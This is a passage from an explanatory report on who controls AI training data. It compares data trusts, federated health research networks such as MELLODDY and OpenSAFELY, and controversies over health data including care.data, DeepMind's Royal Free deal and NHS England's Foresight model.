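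The Serpentine gallery's Choral Data Trust came closest to governing AI training, although it isn't legally a trust. Its 15 choirs recorded songs by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team of curators, lawyers and an independent data steward looked after the recordings as a "trusted data intermediary". Serpentine LLC signs contracts on its behalf.

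The company's powers come from two agreements. In one, singers use their performers' rights (legal rights over recordings of their performances) to set terms for later use of those recordings. The other lets solo singers, whose voices could identify them, authorise the company to exercise their data protection rights. Users have no performers' rights over their clicks, so an intermediary for alignment data would start with less bargaining power.

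When the steward surveyed the singers, only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for their exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with others training one. A single opt-in would have hidden this difference. In a separate online poll about licence terms, 37 people cast over 700 votes and fell into three groups. One group was fairly relaxed about reuse, while the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. Even so, about 80% supported non-commercial sharing with users who credited the choirs and passed the material on under the same terms.

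So the intermediary found terms that most voters could accept, but only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted. In its own summary, Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the gallery acknowledges that participatory decision-making was a challenge. The terms concern who may use the recordings, so the choirs still lack the control over the finished model that Perry and colleagues want contributors to have.

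### A public trust over training data

A public trust could try to control a model through the terms of its data licence. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would collect data from the internet, along with the human ratings used in alignment, and license it to commercial developers. Developers would pay a share of their revenue, which could support artists, for instance. The trust could also require audits and limits on access to the model. The government might order technology companies to transfer their users' data to the trust.

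The trust would also need to know whether developers were using only its data. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks.

1. The trust hides secret pairs of inputs and answers in the data. A model trained on that data should produce the secret answer when the trust enters the matching input.
2. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. The trust repeats some of these stretches to see whether it gets the same result.
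3. The trust checks that the model on sale matches the final saved copy, either with help from the company that supplies the computers or by giving both models the same unusual inputs.

The second check could easily miss a change to a model's values. Suppose training has 1,000 equal stretches and the trust repeats 60 at random, using about 6% of the original computation. If the developer used forbidden data in 50 stretches, the trust has about a 95% chance of catching it. But preference training takes little computation and might fit into a single stretch, which the trust would miss 94% of the time. The trust would do better to always repeat the final stretches, where preference training usually happens. With federated learning, it couldn't repeat those stretches because the data would still be on people's phones.

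Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the second check has no formal guarantee of security. They add that if a developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps the final parameters secret, the trust can do little to confirm which model the public is using. They recommend that governments set up a trust early, because it would lose bargaining power as models became better at generating training data. No government appears to have done so, and developers now generate a great deal of their own training data.

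The proposal leaves most of the trust's internal governance for later. Chan and colleagues want a board as independent as a central bank, with diverse views and strict rules on conflicts of interest. They recognise that companies might still capture it, or that a government might press it to remove embarrassing facts from the training data. Even an honest board would find it hard to justify its decisions, because its beneficiaries would be the entire public. The Global Solutions Initiative points out that this gets harder the more broadly a trust defines its beneficiaries.

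### Why loyalty doesn't settle disagreements about values

A trustee could still do a lot for people whose phones hold alignment data. She could refuse to let them take part in training that rewards flattery, insist on safety tests before a model is released, and sue a coordinator that broke the agreement. She would also have more time than Ana to read the technical documents.

But suppose 600 of her 1,000 beneficiaries want an assistant that talks frankly about illegal drugs, and 400 want one that refuses. She owes loyalty to all of them. Trustees have long dealt with conflicts between beneficiaries, for example when a widow receives the income from an investment and her children will inherit the rest. The widow wants high dividends and the children want growth. The trustee can choose investments that partly satisfy both, because both want money. But a compromise on the assistant, such as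 a vague answer about drugs, might satisfy nobody.

Courts generally ask whether a trustee acted honestly, followed the trust's terms and considered the relevant facts. They are reluctant to replace her judgement with their own, so a court wouldn't choose the values for her. In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, her duty to be fair might count against response X, which group C strongly disliked, but she could defend either Y or Z.

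Undivided loyalty to members can also work against outsiders. A trust would owe no loyalty to a non-member such as David, the stroke patient in the earlier example. The trust's terms could forbid training that endangers others. Or a charity could pursue a public purpose, as Redhead and colleagues recommend for medical records, so that its trustees wouldn't have to put members' wishes first. Either way, whoever writes the terms or the purpose makes the difficult choice about values.

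### Could people choose a trust that shares their values?

The competing trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence propose could avoid this problem. People who want a frank assistant and people who want a cautious one could join different trusts. Each trustee would then have clear instructions, and anyone who changed their mind could switch. This could work well if each trust had its own version of the model and could afford to test and insure it.

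However, trusts that all contribute to one shared model still have to settle their disagreements. If groups A, B and C each form a trust, the coordinator's choice of rule for settling those disagreements will decide whether the model favours X, Y or Z, even if all three trustees are perfectly loyal.

Counting trusts equally would also give group A's members a reason to split into two trusts, since that split was enough to make X win in the earlier example. Splitting would be easy if new trusts were as simple to create as Delacroix and Lawrence want.

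C's trustee could threaten to withdraw, but she would take only a tenth of the data with her, and the coordinator might not mind.

Many people would never choose a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that they might go into publicly funded default trusts, as workers join a default pension scheme. They would get frequent reminders that they can move. If nine people in ten stayed in one default trust and the coordinator weighted trusts by size, the people who wrote that trust's terms would have more influence over the shared model than all the other trustees combined.

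## How do health research networks share control over data and models?

Default data trusts for phone users have only been proposed, but health researchers have spent years sharing sensitive data among organisations that don't fully trust one another. They have trained models across rival drug companies and dozens of hospitals, and run studies on records they never saw. Institutions share control in these networks. Patients can often consent or opt out, but they rarely get a vote on what researchers do with the results.

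### Contracts, committees and secure environments

Members of a data consortium normally sign a contract called a consortium agreement, which many European research projects adapt from a template called DESCA. Under the template, each member has one vote in a general assembly, most decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a member can veto a decision that would seriously damage its own work or legal interests. The assembly can expel a member that commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days. If a member's mistake costs the others money, the template limits what that member owes them, usually to one or two times its share of the budget, unless the member acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The limit binds only the members, so an injured patient could still claim the full amount from whoever is liable.

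A data access committee decides, or advises on, who may use the data and for what. OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing English patient records, has such a committee. On it, representatives of two doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, advise NHS England, which runs the country's health service. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026) records a two-hour meeting on 11 August at which the doctors supported four projects and commented on each.

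One project, from the London borough of Camden, aimed to measure end-of-life care. The doctors pointed out that family doctors (GPs) are no longer paid to keep a register of palliative patients, so a missing entry may mean only that nobody recorded the care. They also objected to sorting patients into "palliative" and "not palliative", because GPs often combine palliative with curative treatment. On a bowel cancer project from the University of Nottingham, they wanted confirmation that the decision to exclude certain patients who had opted out of data sharing came from the study's ethics review. One doctor declared his link with the university.

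Networks also need a common data format. If one hospital stores a diagnosis as a code and another stores it as a sentence, the same program can't count both. Converting the records is tedious, and each site normally has to convert its own.

Some networks keep data in a secure environment, where analysts work and staff check the results before releasing them. A table of averages is fairly easy to check, but a trained model may have memorised individual records, so *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* treats models as a different kind of risk from ordinary statistics. In response to this risk, Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers train a model in its environment but not export it. UK LLC, a British research service that links long-running population studies to other records, has the same rule. The rule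 protects patients well, but a company couldn't put an assistant trained under it on users' phones.

Other networks use federated training, which has let even direct competitors work together.

### MELLODDY: ten rivals and one shared model

MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 and brought together ten drug companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies trained a model to predict which molecules would be active or toxic. Together they had results for about 20 million compounds from more than 40,000 laboratory tests, and they regarded nearly all of this data as trade secrets.

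The ten companies divided the model in two. A shared "trunk" turns a description of a molecule, x, into a list of general features, h = σ(W₀x), where σ is a simple non-linear function. Company n's private "head" then uses those features to predict the results of its own tests, Wₙh. The companies trained W₀ together, and each kept the shared trunk along with its own head, which never left the company. They didn't have to tell each other what they were testing for or agree on what was worth predicting.

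An outside firm audited the platform, each company's security experts reviewed the findings, and all ten companies approved the platform. After that, at least three companies had to review every change to the code. The French AI company Owkin managed the central server, but the partners used a form of secure aggregation that hid even the combined update from Owkin. This mattered because an attacker with one company's update could tell more than 90% of the time whether that company had used a particular compound. Differential privacy would have helped, but it reduced accuracy too much.

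A company's departure was also a security problem. If a rival could tell from the shared trunk that somebody had worked on a certain compound, but could no longer tell after company B left, the rival would know that the compound was B's. As a legal remedy, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups.

The shared models typically did 4% better than a company's own at classifying molecules and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. The range of molecules for which they gave confident predictions grew by 10%. These percentages measure progress towards a perfect score, so the gains are smaller than they sound. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' original classification scores between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. A 4% gain on a score of 0.7 closes 4% of the remaining 0.3, which raises the score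 to 0.712. Computing alone cost $1.189 million in the third year. The European Union and the drug industry's European federation funded the project.

The partners also chose an aggregation rule that gave every data point equal weight, so companies with more data had more influence. They chose it because rules that evened out the companies' influence produced a worse shared model. This choice resembles the one between averaging by device and averaging groups equally in the example with groups A, B and C. The drug companies could settle it by measuring accuracy because they all wanted accurate predictions.

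Drug companies have continued to use federated learning, though not always as equals. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, five companies are running a joint pilot called FAITE for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Through TuneLab, by contrast, Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models, and in return they let it train those models on their data.

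### The tumour initiative: 71 sites and one outline

In the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, hospitals trained a model to outline an aggressive brain cancer, glioblastoma, on scans. Surgeons and radiotherapists need the outline to plan treatment, and no single hospital sees enough cases to train a good model. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites supplied scans that were already public, and the organisers kept six others back for testing, so 49 trained the model on private scans.

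The University of Pennsylvania led the project and ran the server, which combined the updates inside sealed hardware. Each site's ethics board approved the use of its scans, and patients had consented. The organisers also had to satisfy the sites' security officers, who interviewed them and could read the platform's source code. The organisers gave every site written instructions for drawing the outlines, with examples of common mistakes, and explained them in live sessions.

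A model trained only on the public scans scored 0.62 at outlining the part of the tumour relevant to surgery, where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline. The final model did 33% better on scans that the participating sites had set aside, and 27% better at the six sites that took no part in training. A preliminary model, trained on less than half the data, performed about as well as the final one on scans from outside the network. Recruiting and supporting the remaining hospitals took a lot of work and improved accuracy only slightly.

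One participant, Site 48, had drawn some of its outlines wrongly, and nobody noticed until training was over. The researchers then saw that the shared model had scored unusually badly on Site 48's scans throughout training. The site had only 46 patients, so the mistake did little harm. Pati and colleagues suggest that software at each hospital raise an alarm when the model scores badly there. This check would also be useful on phones, because it runs where the data is and the coordinator needs only the warning.

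The researchers released the final models to the public, so a hospital that changed its mind could stop contributing but couldn't recall the copies.

### OHDSI and OpenSAFELY: sending the analysis to the records

Many medical questions can be answered without a shared AI model. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) is an international community whose members convert their records to one format so that the same program can run on every database. *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses* reports around 550 converted databases and draws its lessons from a study that used 52 of them.

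The lead researchers write the analysis program, and each site runs it on its own records and sends back only totals. Before a site sends its totals, a local data steward can check that none covers so few patients that they could be identified. *Research protocol for an observational health data analysis*, the plan for a prostate cancer study, encourages sites to set the minimum group size above five. A site can decline to run a study it objects to. *INSPIRE datahub* describes an African network with the same tools, in which researchers apply to the owners of each dataset for access.

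In 2019 OHDSI researchers compared first treatments for high blood pressure in the records of 4.9 million patients from nine databases. Patients who started on thiazide diuretics had about 15% fewer heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure than those who started on the more popular ACE inhibitors. Such studies can't rule out that other differences between the patients affected the result, but no single hospital could have compared this many patients.

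OpenSAFELY keeps analysts even further from the data. They write their code on made-up records, and the service runs it on the real ones inside the data centres of the two companies that supply most GPs' software. The analysts see only tables and graphs, and OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* requires two trained checkers to approve any result before its release. Gray (2025) notes in *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* that a public log lists all the code users have run. Anyone who suspects a researcher of straying from the approved question can check the log.

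The service began during the pandemic. Its first large study, *OpenSAFELY*, examined COVID-19 deaths among 17 million patients and found that Black and South Asian people were at higher risk even after the researchers allowed for deprivation and other illnesses. A patient notice, Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, reports 200 approved COVID-19 projects and more than 90 research papers. A pilot that began in 2025 and is due to run until March 2027 has opened the service to other health questions.

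NHS England has the final say on ordinary research projects, but the doctors' bodies have more power over projects for planning, commissioning or public health. According to NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services*, representatives of both bodies must approve such a project, as must the health department and NHS England, so either doctors' body can block it. GP practices also have some practical power. The law requires them to take part, but each has to switch the service on, and over 80% had agreed to do so by January, according to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026). The doctors' union told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that the service's transparency was "a key factor" in winning its support. Patients can keep their GP records out through one type of opt-out, but the more general national opt-out doesn't normally apply.

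Under its data access agreement, OpenSAFELY suspends a researcher while it investigates a suspected breach. It can then ban the researcher, the whole team or the organisation, and notify the ethics board and professional regulators. The researcher's employer faces unlimited liability.

None of this has yet governed a large AI model, because OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* rules out neural networks and language models unless a researcher gets exceptional permission. The stated considerations are computing costs, the difficulty of checking the outputs, privacy, and support from patients and GPs. NHS England's *PAG minutes 30 June 2026* (2026) record the doctors' advisers asking whether a University of Bristol project's machine learning complied with the policy. Minutes from OpenSAFELY (2025) mention an outline design for a separate AI environment, but the team could find no obvious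 funding for it in Britain. So OpenSAFELY, the most transparent of these networks, has avoided the question of who should control a trained model.

The table below shows how the four networks divide responsibility. Where no special agreement covers errors, it lists the party that would normally answer for them.

| | Who can refuse a use | Who holds the result | How a member leaves | Who answers for errors | Who pays |
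|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Each company, before the platform's launch; reviewers from at least three for later code changes | Each company: the shared trunk and its own head | Preferably in a group, to protect its secrets | Each company, for how it uses the predictions | The EU and the drug industry |
| Tumour initiative | Each site and its ethics board | Anyone, since the models are public | It disconnects but can't recall the model | Whoever uses the model in treatment | Mainly US public research grants, with engineering help from Intel |
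| OHDSI | Each site, study by study | The study's researchers, who get only totals | It declines the next study | The study's researchers; each site for its own records | Varies by study; drug companies funded the forerunner |
| OpenSAFELY | NHS England; also the health department and doctors' bodies for planning uses | The researchers, who get only checked results | Patients can opt out; the law requires practices to take part | The researcher's organisation, with unlimited liability for breaches | NHS England, the Wellcome Trust and a £25,000 fee per project |

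*Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* describes the drug companies' role in OHDSI's forerunner and says that the US Food and Drug Administration chaired it. The University of Oxford states OpenSAFELY's fee.

### Training language models across hospitals

Hospitals have begun to train language models together, which brings them closer to the problem of a shared assistant. From 2022 to 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia built a network to train models on clinical notes, so that the models could find mentions of medical implants and drug side effects. Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic governments, funded the network.

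Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, write that getting people to work together was harder than connecting their computers. Configuring firewalls took weeks, but agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months, because the institutions needed formal rules on risk and liability before they would trust one another. Doctors, lawyers and programmers also meant different things by terms as basic as "data quality". Peltonen and Chomutare conclude that most of a health research network's budget should go on coordination, governance and helping the professions understand each other.

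They consider the network a success because nine institutions worked together, but they give no figures for the models' performance. They also do not settle who owns a model that institutions in several countries have trained jointly. European law has no framework designed for such networks, and they think the usual workaround, in which the members act as joint controllers, will fail once somebody tests it.

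The US National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* describes a network whose members are writing its rules while they build its models. In 2026 the institute is funding four cancer centres to adapt MedGemma, Google's open medical model, to match patients to clinical trials. Each centre trains a small add-on with its own data, and the network combines the add-ons. The institute and the centres have been working on separate agreements on membership and transactions, and are still drafting committee bylaws. They are also preparing a standard model card that will describe each model's purpose, privacy protections and measured performance.

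*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) draws on the first year of the institute's network to suggest who should do what. One "prime site" sets up the network and is responsible for the shared model. A committee with representatives from the sites oversees the modelling, and security staff vet anyone with a powerful role. For the riskiest projects, the committee would check before training whether the model is likely to memorise patients' records or treat some groups unfairly. Naming a responsible site is sensible because otherwise each hospital can blame the others when something goes wrong.

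The Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle coordinates the Cancer AI Alliance, a network of four American cancer centres, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024). Such networks can be expensive. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* puts the alliance's funding at $40 million, in addition to expertise from seven technology partners.

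### Could phone users run a network like this?

The tumour project's organisers relied on personal contact with the sites. If checking each participant took one hour, one person could check the project's 55 active sites in about seven working days, but would need more than a century to check the 200,000 members of the cooperative in David's case. A coordinator could automate the check, but software that confirms a phone is genuine can't establish whether its owner will follow the rules.

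Enforcement would also be weaker. A university that misuses OpenSAFELY can lose access, its reputation and a lot of money. If Ana broke the rules of a training project, the coordinator could block her account, but she could open another. Suing her would be pointless, and the threat of unlimited liability would deter honest users more than saboteurs. Auditing her would mean inspecting the private messages that federated training was supposed to protect.

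Vetoes also become impractical as a network grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of approving a proposal, ten members will all approve it about 60% of the time. With a hundred members, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

Other parts of these networks would transfer better. A data access committee reviews proposed uses of data, and there might be only a few dozen of these a year even if the data came from a hundred million phones. A committee like the one that advises on OpenSAFELY could read a plan to reward a model for thumbs-up clicks and ask why the company thinks clicks measure what is good for people. It would need the power to refuse, which the doctors have only for some projects. A public log would also work, as Google's list of approved programs already shows, if outsiders could see both how each program changes the model and how it protects privacy.

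Leaving is easier for a phone user than for a drug company because it reveals less about their data. When one of ten companies withdraws, the others can compare the model before and after to try to infer what that company's data contained. If thousands of phone users withdraw on the same day, the change in the model reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

Phone users could also form cooperatives that join a consortium. Ten cooperatives, for example, could sign an agreement, appoint a lead, inspect the code and each test a new model on their own members' comparisons before approving it. The consortium could expel a cooperative that broke the rules. This seems the most promising way to apply the health networks' methods to phones. But each cooperative would have to vouch for thousands of members it barely knows, and it might have too little money to pay for a serious mistake. Ana could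 also have as little say in her cooperative's vote as a patient has in a hospital's.

### What would count as a mistake?

MELLODDY's designers didn't worry much about sabotage. Oldenhof and colleagues reasoned that a company had no real incentive to corrupt the training, because it could damage its own predictions more than its rivals'. That reasoning doesn't hold when people disagree about values, because someone who wants an assistant to refuse questions about contraception could get the model he wants by submitting misleading ratings.

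Honest disagreement is even harder to handle. The tumour researchers could call Site 48's outlines wrong because the participants had agreed on what an outline should show. Pati and colleagues cite variation of 20% when the same expert outlines a tumour again and 28% between experts. But the experts are all trying to trace the same tumour, and written instructions make their outlines more alike.

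Suppose a coordinator runs the same check on people's preferences and finds that the shared model does unusually badly on ratings from group C. The group's members may have clicked carelessly, or they may have understood the task perfectly and want a different assistant. The coordinator can't tell which from the score. Removing an outlying site may be good practice with brain scans, but removing a group with different values could silence a minority and make the remaining data look cleaner.

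Written instructions for raters wouldn't solve this, because whoever wrote them would be choosing the values. The drug companies avoided the problem by keeping their model heads private. That worked for them because one company's predictions don't affect the others, whereas an assistant's answers can affect people who never chose it.

Doctors can agree on how an assistant should behave in some cases, as they can on a tumour's outline. They would agree that it shouldn't encourage David to stop taking his blood thinner because of a few bruises. A consortium of hospitals could write test questions about medicines, run them on every new version of the assistant and publish the results. But the consortium would have no special authority over how frank the assistant should be about politics, or whether it should take its user's side in a family argument.

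For those questions, the doctors' comments on Camden's project are a better example to follow than the check that exposed Site 48. The doctors knew how the records were made, so they could explain why patients might have received care that the data didn't show. A coordinator could give group C the same chance to explain its ratings before anyone decides they are errors.

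## Why have some health data schemes lost public consent?

NHS England consulted doctors about Camden's project before it went ahead, but not about Foresight, an AI model that researchers trained on the medical records of about 57 million people. Organisations representing doctors objected when they found out, and NHS England paused Foresight in the same month that its backers announced it.

Other health data schemes have lost people's consent in similar ways, even though each had a safeguard on paper, such as an opt-out, a consent form, an approval board or a privacy policy. Most people accept medical research on their records, but they object when they learn late, or by accident, that somebody has used their data for a purpose they hadn't heard of.

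### care.data and its successor

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy data from every GP practice in England each month and link it to hospital records. Researchers, health planners and some companies could apply to use the linked data. Patients could opt out.

In January 2014 NHS England sent 26.5 million households a leaflet about care.data, its programme to collect patients' records. The leaflet didn't name the programme or include an opt-out form, and in a BBC poll the next month only 29% of adults remembered getting it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had supplied hospital records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, which used them to help insurers price policies. NHS England postponed the first collection and never rolled the programme out nationally.

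The care.data opt-out didn't work properly. The NHS's central data body admitted in 2015 that it had not applied about 700,000 patients' objections, because applying them as written could also have stopped invitations to cancer screening. By the time it fixed the problem in 2016, the number of objections had reached about 1.2 million. The government closed care.data that July.

With the replacement, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, the NHS repeated the first mistake. It announced the scheme in May 2021 and planned to start collecting records on 1 July. To keep their GP records out, patients had to give their practice a form by 23 June, during the pandemic. In June alone, more than a million people registered for the separate national opt-out, which limits what the NHS passes on for research and planning.

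Ministers first moved the start to September and then dropped the date altogether. They promised that collection would not begin until four things had happened:

- patients could opt out at any time and have data already collected deleted;
- the NHS had cleared the backlog of opt-out forms;
- researchers could work on the data only inside a secure environment;
- the government had run a campaign to explain the plan.

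The collection never started. By 2025 medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for medical privacy, was calling the programme cancelled.

### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In 2015 London's Royal Free hospital trust began giving patient records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, to develop Streams, an app that warned doctors when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury. The app used a standard NHS formula rather than AI. As IBTimes UK's *Did Google and NHS break UK privacy law?* reports, the trust handed over 1.6 million records without telling the patients, many of whom had never had a kidney problem.

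Hospitals don't normally need to ask before sharing a record with people who are treating the patient, because the patient would expect it. The trust relied on this principle. But DeepMind was using the records to test an app, and Fiona Caldicott, then the government's independent adviser on patient data, concluded that the principle didn't cover testing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, took her opinion into account, according to Verdict. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law and told it to establish a proper legal basis, but did not fine it.

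DeepMind had also said that it would not connect the data with Google's products or services. In 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and it closed the panel of outside reviewers that oversaw its health work. The hospitals kept legal control of their records, but patients who had trusted DeepMind's assurances now had to trust Google.

One of the patients, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million. English law allows one person to represent everyone with the same interest without their signing up. But Prismall could then claim only what every member of the group could claim. Some records contained very little, and some patients had already discussed their illness in public. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2024 that a patient in that position had no realistic claim, so the group had none either.

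Patients with stronger cases could still sue individually, but few would. If each claim were worth £500, the total would be £800 million, but no single claim would cover a lawyer's fees.

### Foresight: approved, but by whom?

Foresight uses the events in a patient's medical record to predict the next one, such as a diagnosis, prescription or hospital admission, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a text. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the training data held more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is about 175 events per person. The researchers, from University College London and King's College London, worked inside NHS England's secure environment, and neither the records nor the model left it.

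The GP records came from a collection that the NHS set up in 2020 for COVID-19 purposes only. An agreement from that year gave access to a group of universities coordinated by the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). In *NHS*, the health minister Merron (2025) told Parliament that independent advisers had reviewed the agreement eight times by November 2022. The doctors' advisory group had considered it twice, most recently in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

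Those advisers never reviewed the individual projects. The consortium's own board approved each one, and NHS England's representative on the board had to agree. Merron (2025), in *Medical Records*, listed 71 projects under the agreement. Most have titles such as "COVID-19 and CVD [cardiovascular disease] risk prediction". Project 78 in the consortium's numbering is a generative AI model trained on data from nearly the whole population.

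The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that GP data was being used to train the AI model Foresight. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*, the BMA's David Wrigley says it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct process. The two bodies asked NHS England to stop the processing and report itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025. OpenSAFELY's board was worried enough by the dispute to ask NHS England to make clear that OpenSAFELY and Foresight were unrelated.

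The most detailed case against Foresight is medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO. It points out that the pandemic rules set aside the national opt-out. Some of the million people who opted out in June 2021 could therefore have their records in Foresight's training data, unless they had also given their GP a separate opt-out form.

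It also disputes the claim that researchers had "stripped away" personal information. The NHS had replaced names and numbers with codes but left the dates of medical events. England has about 1,600 births a day, so the dates on which a woman had two children narrow the search to a handful of mothers, and a third date will almost always identify one. Anyone who knew those dates and could search the data would see the rest of her record. This risk is a reason to keep such data in a secure environment. NHS England did so, and no one has shown that Foresight exposed a patient.

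The approval process looks harder to defend. After the row began, NHS England sent the consortium's other pending projects to its independent Advisory Group for Data, which, according to medConfidential, did not support most of them at first. So the board had been applying a looser standard than the advisers would have. Members of the public had helped to review Foresight, but a few volunteers on a panel couldn't replace everyone's GP. Some of the later discussion was also withheld from the public. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) list an update on Foresight under "confidential advice" and don't report its contents.

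Foresight was still on hold after its researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to the preprint, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the team had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and run initial tests. When the pause came, the team had not yet asked for the results to leave the secure environment. The same article, which gives an opponent's account of the ICO's ruling, says the ICO accepted that NHS England, rather than HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, and that the complaint then lapsed. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has since submitted the project for approval.

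Meanwhile the government has relaxed the COVID-only rule. Since February 2026, NHS England has had to share the pandemic GP data with approved studies on other diseases, but only for people who agreed to take part in the study or who can lawfully be included because they lack the capacity to decide. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) describes much more outside scrutiny than Foresight had. NHS England audited how three large studies obtained consent, its data advisers read the consent forms, and a group that included both doctors' bodies checked the results.

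medConfidential had objected beforehand that this would break the "pandemic only" promise without GPs having to tell patients. The objection is weaker where participants really did agree to share their GP records. But the episode does show how little a limit on purpose is worth if the minister who set it can change it with a new order. The new rule gives Foresight no way to use everybody's records for general research, because most of the 57 million never joined a study.

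### The Havasupai and consent as a group

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. Starting in 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from more than 200 of them. Members understood that the work was about diabetes, but the consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders" in general.

The researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the research in 2003 when she attended a student's presentation at the university. The researchers maintained that the form covered the wider work. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and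 return the remaining blood.

A more precise consent form would have solved only part of the problem. Even if a hundred members had knowingly agreed to a study of inbreeding, the findings would also have described the other 550, who get no say when consent is individual.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this gap. CARE is a response to FAIR, an older set of principles for making data easy to find and reuse, which don't cover who might object. Under CARE, an Indigenous people should share in the benefits of research on its data and have authority over how others use that data.

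CARE isn't law, and it works best for a group that already has a way to make decisions. The Havasupai had a tribal council that could ban the university's researchers and go to court. People who share a rare disease or a regional accent usually have nobody who can refuse on their behalf, and some may not want such a representative.

### 23andMe changes hands

The DNA-testing company 23andMe had about 15 million customers, most of whom had agreed to let it use their data for research. In 2023 hackers accessed profile information on about 6.9 million people. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £2.31 million in June 2025, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. By then 23andMe was bankrupt and selling its assets, the most valuable of which was its customers' data.

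One DNA testing company's privacy policy promised not to share genetic data with insurers or employers without consent, but also said the company could sell customers' information if it went bankrupt. Few people read that far, and American health privacy law, which binds doctors and insurers, generally doesn't cover companies that sell DNA tests to consumers.

The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million for 23andMe. More than two dozen states went to court to stop any sale without customers' express consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked 23andMe to delete their data. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit founded by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with a bid of $305 million, or about $20 per customer.

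TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let people delete their data, so the sale turned out fairly well for customers. But they didn't choose the buyer. They could only leave, which didn't remove their data from completed research. Their relatives, who share much of their DNA, couldn't opt out.

### What do people accept?

The public can reject a particular scheme and still support the use of health records. In 2016 two citizens' juries in England, with 17 members each, spent several days hearing from experts and then voted on how much control patients should have over their records. Of the 34 jurors, 33 supported using records for public benefit beyond a patient's own care. Among these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted researchers to ask patients first, and three would have given patients no choice.

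People worry more when companies use their health data. In a survey of about 2,000 British adults that the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, published the same year, 61% said they would rather let companies do research with health data than lose the benefits, but 17% wouldn't allow it under any circumstances. Most of those who accepted it wanted a clear public benefit and strong security, and many ruled out insurance and marketing altogether. The actuaries' use of NHS hospital records for insurance was therefore among the uses people were least likely to accept.

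Three further juries met in 2021 to consider how the NHS had shared data during the pandemic. They trusted OpenSAFELY more than the other schemes they examined, partly because of its openness. Jurors generally wanted an independent body that included members of the public to decide the future of such schemes.

Juries are small, and the organisers choose the witnesses. Most patients will never spend several days studying data governance, so a jury shows what people might accept after a good explanation, which care.data's leaflet didn't give them. Still, the conditions juries set are consistent enough to use. The backers of Foresight could have asked for approval and would have had a good chance of getting it under these conditions, since its purpose was medical and its data stayed inside the NHS.

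### Do opt-outs cost lives?

Many researchers think that critics consider the harm from using data but ignore the harm from not using it. If sick people, or people from one ethnic group, are missing from the records, doctors may draw the wrong conclusions about them. The British Heart Foundation, which supported Foresight, argued that data on the whole population would let the model make unbiased predictions, including for rare conditions. Including everyone can reduce bias but wouldn't eliminate it, because records also reflect who got to see a doctor and what the doctor wrote down.

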